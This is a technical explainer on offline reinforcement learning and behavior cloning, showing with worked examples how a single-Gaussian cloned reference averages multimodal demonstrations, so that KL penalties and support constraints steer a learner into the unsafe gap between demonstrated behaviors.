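# Staying close to an averaged policy when demonstrations contain several distinct behaviors

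## Cloned policies and why learners are kept close to them

In imitation learning, a program learns to act from recordings of someone else acting. The recordings might show a racing driver who steers around an obstacle on the track, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. Both work, and the driver has no particular preference. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to show how the simplest kind of copying fails. The program learns to steer somewhere between left and right, and drives into the obstacle.

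Researchers call the recordings *demonstrations*. Each one pairs a *state* (what the driver could see and how fast the car was going) with the *action* the driver took (how far to turn the wheel). A *policy* is any rule that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions. The *behavior policy* is the true distribution of actions, given a state, that produced the demonstrations. At the obstacle, it has two *modes*, which are separate clusters of actions for the same state, one of left turns and one of right turns. Its *support* is the set of actions to which it gives more than negligible probability, here the two clusters. The *gap* is the region between them, with "straight ahead" in the middle.

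Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, define multimodality exactly. For each state $s$, they cover the demonstrated actions with finitely many sets $C_1(s), \dots, C_K(s)$ and require the smallest distance between any two sets to be greater than zero. The demonstrations are *multimodal* at $s$ if there are two or more sets. Because the definition applies to each state separately, a dataset can be multimodal in a few states and have a single mode everywhere else. For example, the same drivers would have a single mode on an empty straight.

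In the driving case, the gap is worse than missing data because a path that passes the obstacle on the left can't gradually change into one that passes on the right without crossing the obstacle, as Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026) note in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*. Not every gap has this problem. If drivers take a bend at either 80 or 100 km/h, 90 is probably fine even though nobody has demonstrated it.

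Modes can come from differences in taste or skill between demonstrators, or from something the demonstrator knew and the learner doesn't. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, recorded a planner that saw the whole map of a 5-by-5-metre area, then trained policies that see only a 3-by-3-metre window around the robot. The planner may have gone left because of something outside that window, so two recordings that look almost identical to the learner can go opposite ways.

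### Copying the demonstrations

*Behavior cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, is supervised learning on demonstrated state-action pairs. Its most basic version is a *regression policy*, which outputs one action per state and is trained to minimize the squared distance to the demonstrated actions. The mean of those actions minimizes this error, so if half the demonstrations steer left around an obstacle and half steer equally far right, the best-fitting policy goes straight into it. However, Machado and Antonelo (2026) point out in *Diffusion-2BC* that a real network, being finite, may settle on one of the demonstrated behaviors instead.

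Peng and colleagues trained a regression policy for a simulated walking robot on about 10,000 planner trajectories. It collided in 56% of test runs on maps with obstacle counts from the training data, and in 80% on maps with new counts. They attribute this to averaging, but say they have not proved it for each collision. In their results, a diffusion policy, which can represent paths around either side of an obstacle, collided about as often (55% and 81%), so averaging can't be the only cause of collisions on those maps.

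### Why a learner that seeks reward needs a leash

A clone can at best be about as good as the people it copies. *Offline reinforcement learning* aims to do better by learning a reward-seeking policy from a fixed dataset in which each record also includes the reward received and the state that came next. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) stress in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the data is collected once and the learner doesn't interact with the environment until training is over. This is attractive in fields where trial and error is expensive, like robotics and healthcare, or dangerous, like driving.

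Most such methods learn a *value function* $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below one. In the common version known as Q-learning, training pushes the estimate for each recorded pair toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward and $s'$ the next state. The trouble is in the maximum. The network has trained only on recorded actions, but the maximum runs over all actions, including ones that nobody took. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*.

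No driver hit the obstacle, so the dataset contains no crash and no bad reward for steering straight. The network has learned to assign high values to steering left and steering right. Nothing in its training stops it from assigning a high value to steering straight as well, and a smooth function will tend to do so.

Maximization keeps random errors from canceling out. Suppose ten actions are all worth zero, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten is +1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate almost always picks an overestimate. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the general version of this argument and adds that errors may vary far more on actions the data covers poorly. The worst overestimates are therefore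 likely to be on actions outside the data's support, and an optimizer will pick those actions.

The error then spreads backward, because an inflated value at $s'$ becomes part of the training target for the state before it. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) show in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that the total error after a round of training is at most that round's new error plus $\gamma$ times the largest expected error carried over from the next state. A learner with access to the environment would eventually try the overrated action, crash, and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't try the action.

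Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same stream of data from a simulated hopping robot, but only one of them chose the actions. The other did clearly worse in every trial. When they gave an agent a million recorded steps from an expert, it soon began choosing actions the expert would not take, and its value estimates diverged. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with expert data for another simulated robot, where the returns were negative but the estimated values were enormous. More data did not fix the problem, so ordinary overfitting is unlikely to be the cause.

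The usual remedy is *conservatism*, which limits the learned policy to behavior close to, or supported by, the demonstrations, where the value estimates are meaningful. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still describes regularizing toward data-supported actions as a common strategy.

### Two ways to measure distance

Keeping a policy close to something requires a measure of distance between distributions. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

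$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\left[\log p(a) - \log q(a)\right].$$

It isn't symmetric, because the average runs over actions drawn from $p$ alone. Write $\pi_b$ for the behavior policy, $\hat\pi$ for a model of it, $\pi$ for the policy under training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the *reference policy*, the fixed policy that the learner pays a penalty for departing from. The two directions are then

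$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_b \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_b(\cdot|s)}\left[\log \pi_b(a|s) - \log \hat\pi(a|s)\right],$$

$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot|s)}\left[\log \pi(a|s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\right].$$

Forward KL is averaged over the demonstrators' actions. It heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to any of those actions, but does not explicitly penalize extra probability elsewhere. Reverse KL is averaged over the policy's own actions, so the policy is penalized for acting where the reference has little probability, with no explicit penalty for leaving out one of the reference's modes.

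A toy version of the obstacle with three possible actions shows the difference. Half the drivers go left, half go right and none go straight. The table compares two candidate policies with the drivers, using natural logarithms.

| Candidate policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | infinite | 0.69 |
| Left, straight and right, a third each | 0.41 | infinite |

The policy that hits the obstacle one time in three is far better than the one that always goes left when measured by forward KL, but infinitely worse when measured by reverse KL.

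Both directions of KL appear in the same pipeline, at different stages. Cloning usually works by *maximum likelihood*, picking the model that makes the recorded actions most probable, and Datres and colleagues note that with unlimited data this amounts to minimizing forward KL. The conservative penalty normally uses reverse KL. So the step that builds the reference only weakly penalizes probability in the gap, and the next step relies on that reference to determine where it is safe to act.

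### The penalized objective

With a KL penalty, the learner solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot|s)}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big) \Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ sets the price of straying. A large $\alpha$ gives something near the reference, and a small one lets the value function take over. On paper the constraint is often a hard limit on distance, which practitioners then replace with a penalty term, as *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

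This is closeness in *density*, meaning that the learned policy has to roughly match the reference's probabilities. Suppose 95 drivers in 100 pass on the left and 5 on the right, and passing on the right is much faster. Under reverse KL against the drivers' true distribution, the penalty is 0.05 for always going left but 3.0 for always going right, even though passing on the right is in the data and works.

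Requiring closeness only in *support* removes that penalty. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines the allowed set as all actions with $\pi_b(a|s) > \epsilon$ for some small threshold $\epsilon$. Left and right both qualify, so the learner may choose freely between them. Kumar and colleagues first argued for this approach on the grounds that if the demonstrators acted almost at random, a policy that has to match their density will also act almost at random, even when the data would be enough to learn a good policy.

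Mao and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a policy can improve under a density constraint. If the KL divergence between the learned and behavior policies, in either direction, is at most $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ sets the allowed distance, the learned policy's expected return can exceed the behavior policy's by at most $\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This bound is very loose, so the 95-to-5 example is the more persuasive argument. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the added term is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon}$, but no policy can get a return above $100\,R_{\max}$, so the bound is uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is tiny.

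Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put the options on one scale. Their optimal policy has the form

$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_b(a|s)^{\lambda/\alpha} \, \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\alpha\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several actions, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the data. At $\lambda = \alpha$ this is the solution of the KL-penalized problem. At $\lambda = 0$ the policy depends on which actions the demonstrators take with nonzero probability (their support), but not on how likely each one is. As $\lambda$ grows large, the value function loses its influence and the policy imitates the demonstrators.

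### The behavior policy and its stand-in

All of these formulas contain $\pi_b$, and nobody has $\pi_b$. There is only a sample of what it did. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, are careful about this. They define the behavior policy as the conditional distribution of actions given states in the dataset, which exists even if many different people or programs collected the data. Then they fit a model to it by maximum likelihood,

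$$\hat\pi_b = \arg\max_{\hat\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \hat\pi(a|s)\right],$$

and give that model a name of its own, the *cloned policy*. In practice it is usually the clone that serves as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The substitution matters because computing reverse KL requires the reference's probability for actions the learner proposes, and many of those actions appear nowhere in the dataset. The clone supplies that probability, but for actions outside the data, the value depends heavily on the kind of model used for the clone. Wu and colleagues describe a form of the divergence that needs no clone and is estimated by training a classifier-like function on samples from the learner and the dataset. But in 2026, Han and colleagues still describe fitting the clone by maximum likelihood as common practice.

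So in practice, staying close to the data means staying close to the clone, and the two are the same only if the clone fits the data well. If the clone is a single bell curve over steering angles, its peak sits at the mean of the left and right turns, which points at the obstacle. This clone is an *averaged reference*, and a penalty for leaving it pulls the learner toward the gap between the two turns.

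Developers of language models use the same kind of penalty in fine-tuning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reference is usually the model before fine-tuning. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which fine-tunes a model to answer customer reviews, starts with a KL constraint toward the behavior policy and then relaxes it toward a support constraint, much as in robotics.

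Researchers disagree about what to do with an averaged reference. Some want to model the behavior policy with a *generative policy*, which samples actions from a flexible model, such as a mixture or a diffusion model, and so can represent every mode. Others would change the constraint, such as by basing it on support or on distance to individual recorded actions, so that it depends less on the shape of the cloned policy. Datres and colleagues find limited multimodality in standard robotic simulation benchmarks, where regression policies remain competitive, which gives reason to doubt that the problem is common. Some researchers also doubt that staying close to a plain imitator, even one that copies the behavior policy perfectly, constrains a learner enough when it optimizes hard for reward.

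## How averaging misplaces the reference, and what the penalty then does

Suppose steering is a single number, with −1 for a left turn around the obstacle, +1 for a right turn and 0 for straight ahead. Half the demonstrated actions come from a normal distribution centered at −1 and half from one centered at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nearly all the data then lie within 0.3 of −1 or +1, and only about 0.1% lie in the gap between −0.7 and 0.7. With this example, we can calculate the cloned policy, the size of the penalty and the learner's final policy.

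### Squared error returns the mean

Take one state, and let $f$ be the action that a regression policy outputs there and $\bar a$ the mean of the demonstrated actions. Write the error as $a - f = (a - \bar a) + (\bar a - f)$, square it and average over the data. The cross term vanishes because $a - \bar a$ averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-f)^2\right] = (f-\bar a)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a).$$

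The variance doesn't depend on the policy, so the error is smallest when $f = \bar a$. In the example, this means steering at 0, with an average squared error of 1.01. A policy that always turns left, as half the drivers did, has an error of 2.01 and so looks about twice as bad. More data and a larger network don't help, since both bring the policy closer to the mean.

*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) derives this result for neural networks in general and explains what it means for problems with several right answers. One example is a robot arm with two links, of lengths 0.8 and 0.2, that can reach many points with its elbow either up or down. A network that learns joint angles from examples of both will average them, and the average of two correct solutions need not be a solution. For instance, when the links are at a right angle, the hand is 0.82 from the shoulder, but averaging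 the two sets of angles straightens the arm and puts the hand 1.0 away.

Bishop also tried a toy problem with 1,000 points scattered around a wavy curve. A small network predicted the curve's height from the horizontal position very well. When he swapped the two variables, so that some inputs had three valid outputs, even a larger and carefully tuned network fitted the same points badly. He then had the network output the weights, centers and widths of several Gaussians. With three Gaussians, this *mixture density network* recovered all three branches.

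### Fitting a single Gaussian

A KL penalty needs a reference that gives probabilities, so a single output action won't do. The usual choice is a Gaussian whose mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ depend on the state. Maximum likelihood picks the values that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \hat\pi(a)\right] = \log \sigma + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(a-\mu)^2\right]}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

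For any $\sigma$, the best $\mu$ is the mean of the data, by the same argument as before. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero then gives $\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(a)$. So the clone matches the mean and variance of the demonstrations but captures nothing else about them. As Bishop points out, least squares gives the same result for a Gaussian as for any other distribution with the same mean and variance. Drivers who each pick a side therefore produce the same clone as drivers whose steering is spread across the whole road, if the two groups have the same mean and variance.

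In the example, the clone has mean 0 and variance 1.01. Of that variance, 1 comes from the distance between the modes and the mean, and 0.01 from the spread within each mode. About 51% of the clone's samples fall in the gap, compared with 0.1% of the data. The clone's density is highest at 0, where it is 1.64 times the density at either mode. The true density is lower at 0 than at the modes by a factor of more than $10^{21}$.

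Training did not fail here. Cloning minimizes the forward KL from the data to the clone, which is 1.61 *nats* (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for this averaged fit. It is much higher, 99.3 nats, for a Gaussian that fits the left mode perfectly and ignores the right one.

An *exponential family* is a set of distributions defined by a few chosen statistics; the Gaussian family, for example, uses $a$ and $a^2$. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that if a member of such a family matches the data's averages for those statistics, it is the unique closest member in forward KL. Letting the variance differ from state to state doesn't solve the problem. Bishop plotted such a fit for his toy problem, and it was still poor where several outputs were valid.

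The damage is smaller when one mode dominates. If 95% of the drivers go left, the clone's mean is −0.9, which is well inside the left mode. But its standard deviation is about 0.45, more than four times the mode's, and a third of its samples still fall in the gap.

Offline reinforcement learning methods have commonly used a single Gaussian to estimate the behavior policy. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) list several earlier examples in *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets*. *Learning on One Mode* (2024) notes that most weighted imitation methods similarly use a Gaussian with one mode for the learned policy itself.

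### The penalty reverses the ranking

The table gives the reverse KL, in nats, of two narrow policies, each a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. One steers straight at the obstacle, and the other copies the drivers who turn right.

| Policy | Against the averaged reference | Against the true mixture |
|---|---|---|
| In the gap (mean 0) | 1.81 | 42.7 |
| On a mode (mean +1) | 2.31 | 0.69 |

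The policy that hits the obstacle is far worse when measured against the people who produced the data, but slightly better when measured against the policy cloned from them.

The first column follows from the formula for two Gaussians,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

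The two policies are equally narrow, so their penalties differ only in the term with the means, which adds $1/2.02 \approx 0.5$ for the policy on the mode. In the second column, 0.69 is $\log 2$, the penalty for ignoring half of the drivers.

The penalty is $\alpha$ per nat, so if the value function rates both policies equally, the averaged reference favors the gap by about $0.5\alpha$. This preference is weak, and a value function that rates the mode higher by more than that will overcome it. The more serious problem is that, in the gap, the penalty no longer guards against overrated actions that nobody tried, which is its purpose. With the true mixture as reference, the value function would have to overrate the gap by about $42\alpha$ before the learner preferred it.

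Researchers often call reverse KL *mode-seeking* because a policy that minimizes it tends to settle on one mode of the target. Cai and colleagues recommend it for this reason, but in a form that uses data samples instead of a cloned reference. A Gaussian clone has only one mode, at 0, so a policy that minimizes reverse KL to the clone tends to settle there.

### Where the learner ends up

The narrow policies are only two candidates. The best policy overall under the penalty has an exact formula. For a given state, define

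$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, \exp\left(Q(a)/\alpha\right),$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the definition of KL and rearranging shows that, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(a)\right] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The left side is the penalized objective. On the right, only the last term depends on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. This is essentially Dymetman's proof. He notes that researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language-model fine-tuning arrived at the formula largely independently. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result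 as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward.

The tilt multiplies the reference's probabilities, so the reference's shape carries over to the learned policy. Suppose steering further right is always better, so that $Q(a) = c\,a$ with $c > 0$. Tilting the averaged reference then gives another Gaussian with the same variance of 1.01 and a mean of $1.01\,c/\alpha$. As $c/\alpha$ grows, this mean moves from the obstacle toward the right mode, through every point in the gap.

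Tilting the true mixture instead moves each mode by only $0.01\,c/\alpha$, but raises the right mode's weight to $1/(1+e^{-2c/\alpha})$. The main change is therefore that the learner goes right more often.

| $c/\alpha$ | Averaged reference: mean of the optimum | Averaged reference: share in the gap | True mixture: weight on the right mode | True mixture: center of the right mode | True mixture: share in the gap |
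|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 51% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 46% | 73% | 1.005 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 33% | 88% | 1.01 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.02 | 9% | 98% | 1.02 | 0.1% |

At $c/\alpha = 1$, the policy's mean has reached the right mode, but the policy is still ten times as wide as the mode. A third of its samples fall in the gap, and another 39% lie beyond 1.3, past the mode, where there are almost no data. At $c/\alpha = 2$, few samples fall in the gap, but only because the policy has overshot the mode, and about 76% of its samples lie beyond 1.3. No choice of $\alpha$ gives a policy that behaves like the drivers who turn right.

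A linear $Q$ is a simplification that doesn't penalize the gap between the demonstrated behaviors. If the value function reflected the crashes that steering straight causes, the factor $\exp(Q/\alpha)$ would remove nearly all the probability from the gap under either reference. But the data contain no crashes to learn this from, so the value function can't correct the probability that the averaged reference puts there.

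### Thresholds on the density

A support constraint, which allows any action whose density under the reference exceeds a threshold, also depends on the reference's shape. With the true mixture, a sensible threshold allows two short intervals, one around each mode. But the actions allowed under a single Gaussian always form one interval centered on the mean, so any threshold low enough to allow both −1 and +1 also allows everything between them.

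The same is true with more than one action dimension. A Gaussian's allowed set is then a filled ellipse or ellipsoid, so a straight line between any two allowed actions stays inside the set.

Making the threshold stricter removes good actions before bad ones. The clone's density is 0.40 at the obstacle and 0.24 at the modes, so a threshold of 0.3 forbids actions near the center of either mode but still allows steering straight at the obstacle. If 95% of drivers go left, a strict threshold can keep the left mode and exclude most of the gap between the modes, but only by excluding the right mode too.

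### Two small divergences can hide a large one

A safety argument needs $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{trusted})$ to be small, where the trusted policy is that of the demonstrators. Cloning tries to make $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted} \,\|\, \text{reference})$ small, and the penalty keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$ small. In general, even a good clone and a strong penalty together don't guarantee that $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{trusted})$ is small.

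Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third without being close to each other. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the divergence between the two can be infinite, however small their divergences from the third are (Proposition 1).

The counterexample needs only a yes-or-no action. Suppose the trusted driver never steers at the obstacle, the clone does so once in 200 decisions, and the learned policy is identical to the clone. The forward KL from the driver to the clone is then 0.005, and the penalty is zero because the policy hasn't moved from the clone. But the policy sometimes steers at the obstacle, which the driver never does, so its KL divergence from the driver is infinite. More data can make the clone's mistakes rarer, but the policy's divergence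 from the driver stays infinite as long as any remain.

A single decision is less risky than the infinite divergence suggests, because the policy still crashes only once in 200 times. *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. Unlike KL divergence, it obeys the triangle inequality, and Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the square root of half the KL divergence. So if both known divergences are at most 0.01, the policy can give at most 14% of its probability to actions that the trusted policy never takes. This bound gives some protection, but rare mistakes add up over a long drive. With a one in 200 chance of crashing at each decision, the chance of at least one crash in 200 decisions is 63%.

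The two-Gaussian example lacks even that protection. The known divergences for the policy in the gap are 1.61 and 1.81, and for values that high Pinsker's inequality allows any total variation up to its maximum of 1. The third divergence is 42.7. Halving the widths of each mode and the policy would raise the first two to only 2.3 and 2.5, but the third to about 185.

If three distributions are Gaussian, and the first is close to the second and the second to the third in KL divergence, then the first is also close to the third. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find the exact limit in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*. When $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal N_1 \| \mathcal N_2) = \epsilon_1$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal N_2 \| \mathcal N_3) = \epsilon_2$ are both small, $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal N_1 \| \mathcal N_3)$ is at most about $\epsilon_1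 + \epsilon_2 + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_2}$. For example, if the first two divergences are both 0.01, the third can be as large as about 0.04.

The middle term of the inequality is the divergence from the reference to the trusted policy, and cloning minimizes the opposite direction. However, Xiao and colleagues report that *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021), which proved the first, looser version of the inequality, also bounded how far the two directions can differ between Gaussians. So if the demonstrators' actions are close to Gaussian in each state, a policy near a good Gaussian clone is also near the demonstrators. These results don't apply to a mixture of two separate modes, which isn't Gaussian.

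Any extra probability in the reference can cause the problem, even when there are no modes, as in the yes-or-no counterexample. Averaging is just one way to put a lot of extra probability in a bad place. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem, on novel situations, concerns imitators that don't average.

### A reference that is too certain away from the data

At the obstacle, the clone's variance is too large. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found a separate defect where the variance is too small. They studied learners that keep interacting with the environment while a KL penalty holds them near a clone of a few expert demonstrations. Such learners often visit states that the expert never visited. A good reference would have high variance there, but the variance of the neural-network clones they tested fell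 toward zero away from the expert's path.

Low variance matters because of how the penalty pulls on the policy. For a Gaussian reference with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the slope of the log density at action $a$ is

$$\nabla_a \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) = -\frac{a - \mu_0}{\sigma_0^2}.$$

This term enters the gradient that updates the policy. For an action 0.5 away from the mean, its slope is about 0.5 when the variance is 1.01, but 50 when the variance is 0.01 and 500 when it is 0.001. A small variance therefore pushes the learner strongly toward the clone's mean in states where the clone's predictions are unreliable.

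Rudner and colleagues tested the effect of variance alone. They fixed the reference's mean at a function that achieves 60% of the best possible performance on simulated walking and running tasks, then set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and returns fell or grew more slowly. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow. Since the mean was the same in every run, a badly placed mean can't explain the differences between runs.

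The proposed remedy is a reference based on a *Gaussian process*, a model that predicts by comparing a new state with the stored demonstrations. Its variance is small near those demonstrations and grows with distance. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, a learner using this reference reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps, while a leading alternative method needed four times as many.

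The experiments tested whether the variance was responsible by giving several references the Gaussian process's mean and changing only the variance. That mean alone opens the door about 80% of the time. With variances from ordinary neural-network methods, the learner's success rate never got above 20%. With the Gaussian process's own variance, it came close to 100%. The neural-network references already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so setting a minimum isn't enough; the reference has to become less certain as the learner moves away from the demonstration data.

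Training takes longer with the Gaussian process. On one running task, a round took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 data points, and 47 seconds with 15,000. In that task, though, 1,000 points from one demonstration worked as well as all 15,000.

Using a Gaussian process doesn't fix the averaged reference, because it still predicts a single Gaussian in any one state. If half the nearby demonstrations go left and half go right, its mean will be somewhere between them. A mixture model could represent both turns at the obstacle but still be badly overconfident on an unfamiliar road.

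### Methods with no explicit reference

Some algorithms never fit a clone, so it might seem that they have nothing to average. The simplest is TD3+BC, from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It adds one term to TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and also rescales the states. In each state, the policy outputs one action $f$, chosen to maximize

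$$\lambda\, Q(f) - \mathbb{E}\left[(a-f)^2\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on value and the average runs over the actions recorded in that state. Each recorded action pulls on the policy directly. But by the same algebra as before, the average squared distance equals $(f-\bar a)^2$ plus a constant. That is also the shape of the penalty from a Gaussian reference centered on the mean. With $Q = c\,a$, the best output is $\bar a + \lambda c/2$, which again slides through the gap.

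With this small change, Fujimoto and Gu matched the best methods of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks. They saw no fundamental reason to prefer one measure of distance to another, and chose theirs for simplicity. That is reasonable when the demonstrations have a single mode, but when they have two, the choice of measure can determine whether the car hits the obstacle.

*Advantage-weighted* cloning looks safer, because it starts from the correct target. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive the penalized optimum with the true behavior policy as the reference, so for the example their target is the well-behaved tilted mixture. They then fit a policy to this target by forward KL, which turns out to be cloning with weights:

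$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\exp\left(A(s,a)/\alpha\right)\log\pi(a|s)\right].$$

Here $A$ is the *advantage*, how much better an action is than the average in that state. This needs no model of the behavior policy, because the recorded actions are already samples from it. But it needs the exact density of the learned policy. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022), this requirement limits the policy to distributions with a tractable formula. The usual choice is a Gaussian.

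A Gaussian fitted by forward KL matches the mean and variance of its target, so this last step averages the modes again. At $c/\alpha = 1$, the target puts 88% of its weight on the right mode and 0.1% in the gap. The Gaussian fitted to it has a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.66, and 44% of its samples fall in the gap. As the right turn's advantage grows, the fit approaches the right mode and, unlike the tilted clone, doesn't overshoot it. At $c/\alpha = 2$, its mean is 0.98, but 16% of its samples are still in the gap. Weighting therefore helps when one mode is clearly better, but does almost nothing when the modes are about equally good, as for the racing driver.

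In *Latent-Variable Advantage-Weighted Policy Optimization for Offline RL*, Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2022) observed this in a simple navigation task with demonstrations on both sides of an obstacle. They trained AWAC, a widely used advantage-weighted method, with a Gaussian policy. Most of the actions it sampled at the start were between the two modes, and the agent collided. They also report that AWAC struggled on datasets from mixed sources even with a mixture-of-Gaussians policy, so the single Gaussian can't be its only problem.

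Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same effect in larger tasks. They merged recordings of simulated bodies that had learned different tasks, such as standing, walking and running. Merging lowered the performance of all three offline methods they tested, by an average of 18% to 29%, although the merged data contained everything in the original sets. For one state in a running task, they plotted AWAC's target distribution along one action dimension and the Gaussian closest to it. With the merged data, the Gaussian's mean was very far from the target's.

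They first suspected that this poor fit was part of the cause, but dropped the idea. Replacing the Gaussian with more flexible distributions, or switching to reverse KL, made performance collapse, and they concluded that the Gaussian had a useful regularizing effect. Larger networks helped far more. Their plot confirms that the misplaced mean occurs in a realistic task, but it didn't limit the learner's performance in their experiments.

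## The case for modeling every mode in the reference

On this view, it is sound to penalize distance from the demonstrators but a mistake to model them with a single Gaussian. The remedy is to keep the penalty and fit a model that can represent several modes. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, say that a single-peaked reference takes the demonstrations' center of mass, which makes the penalty misleading. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add that the learner may drift toward actions nobody took, or the penalty may treat a demonstrated mode as if it were outside the data.

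People who hold this view disagree about whether to replace the policy as well as the reference. Gao and colleagues want both to be flexible, because the best policy under the penalty can have several modes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior*, replace only the reference. Their learned policy outputs one action per state, which is enough if that action lies in a good mode.

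### What a correct reference charges for

Suppose the reference gives mode $k$ a weight $w_k$ and the learned policy gives it $v_k$. If the modes barely overlap, the penalty splits into two sums:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \sum_k v_k \ln\frac{v_k}{w_k} + \sum_k v_k\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref},k}),$$

where $\pi_k$ and $\pi_{\text{ref},k}$ are the two distributions within mode $k$. The logarithms are the price of using some modes more often than the demonstrators did. The other terms are the price of acting differently within a mode.

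In the steering example, the penalty for always turning right and ignoring the left mode is only $\ln 2$ (0.69 nats). The penalty for always turning left is the same, so it doesn't affect which side the learner picks. The penalty also grows slowly with the number of modes, reaching 2.3 nats for committing to one of ten equally common modes.

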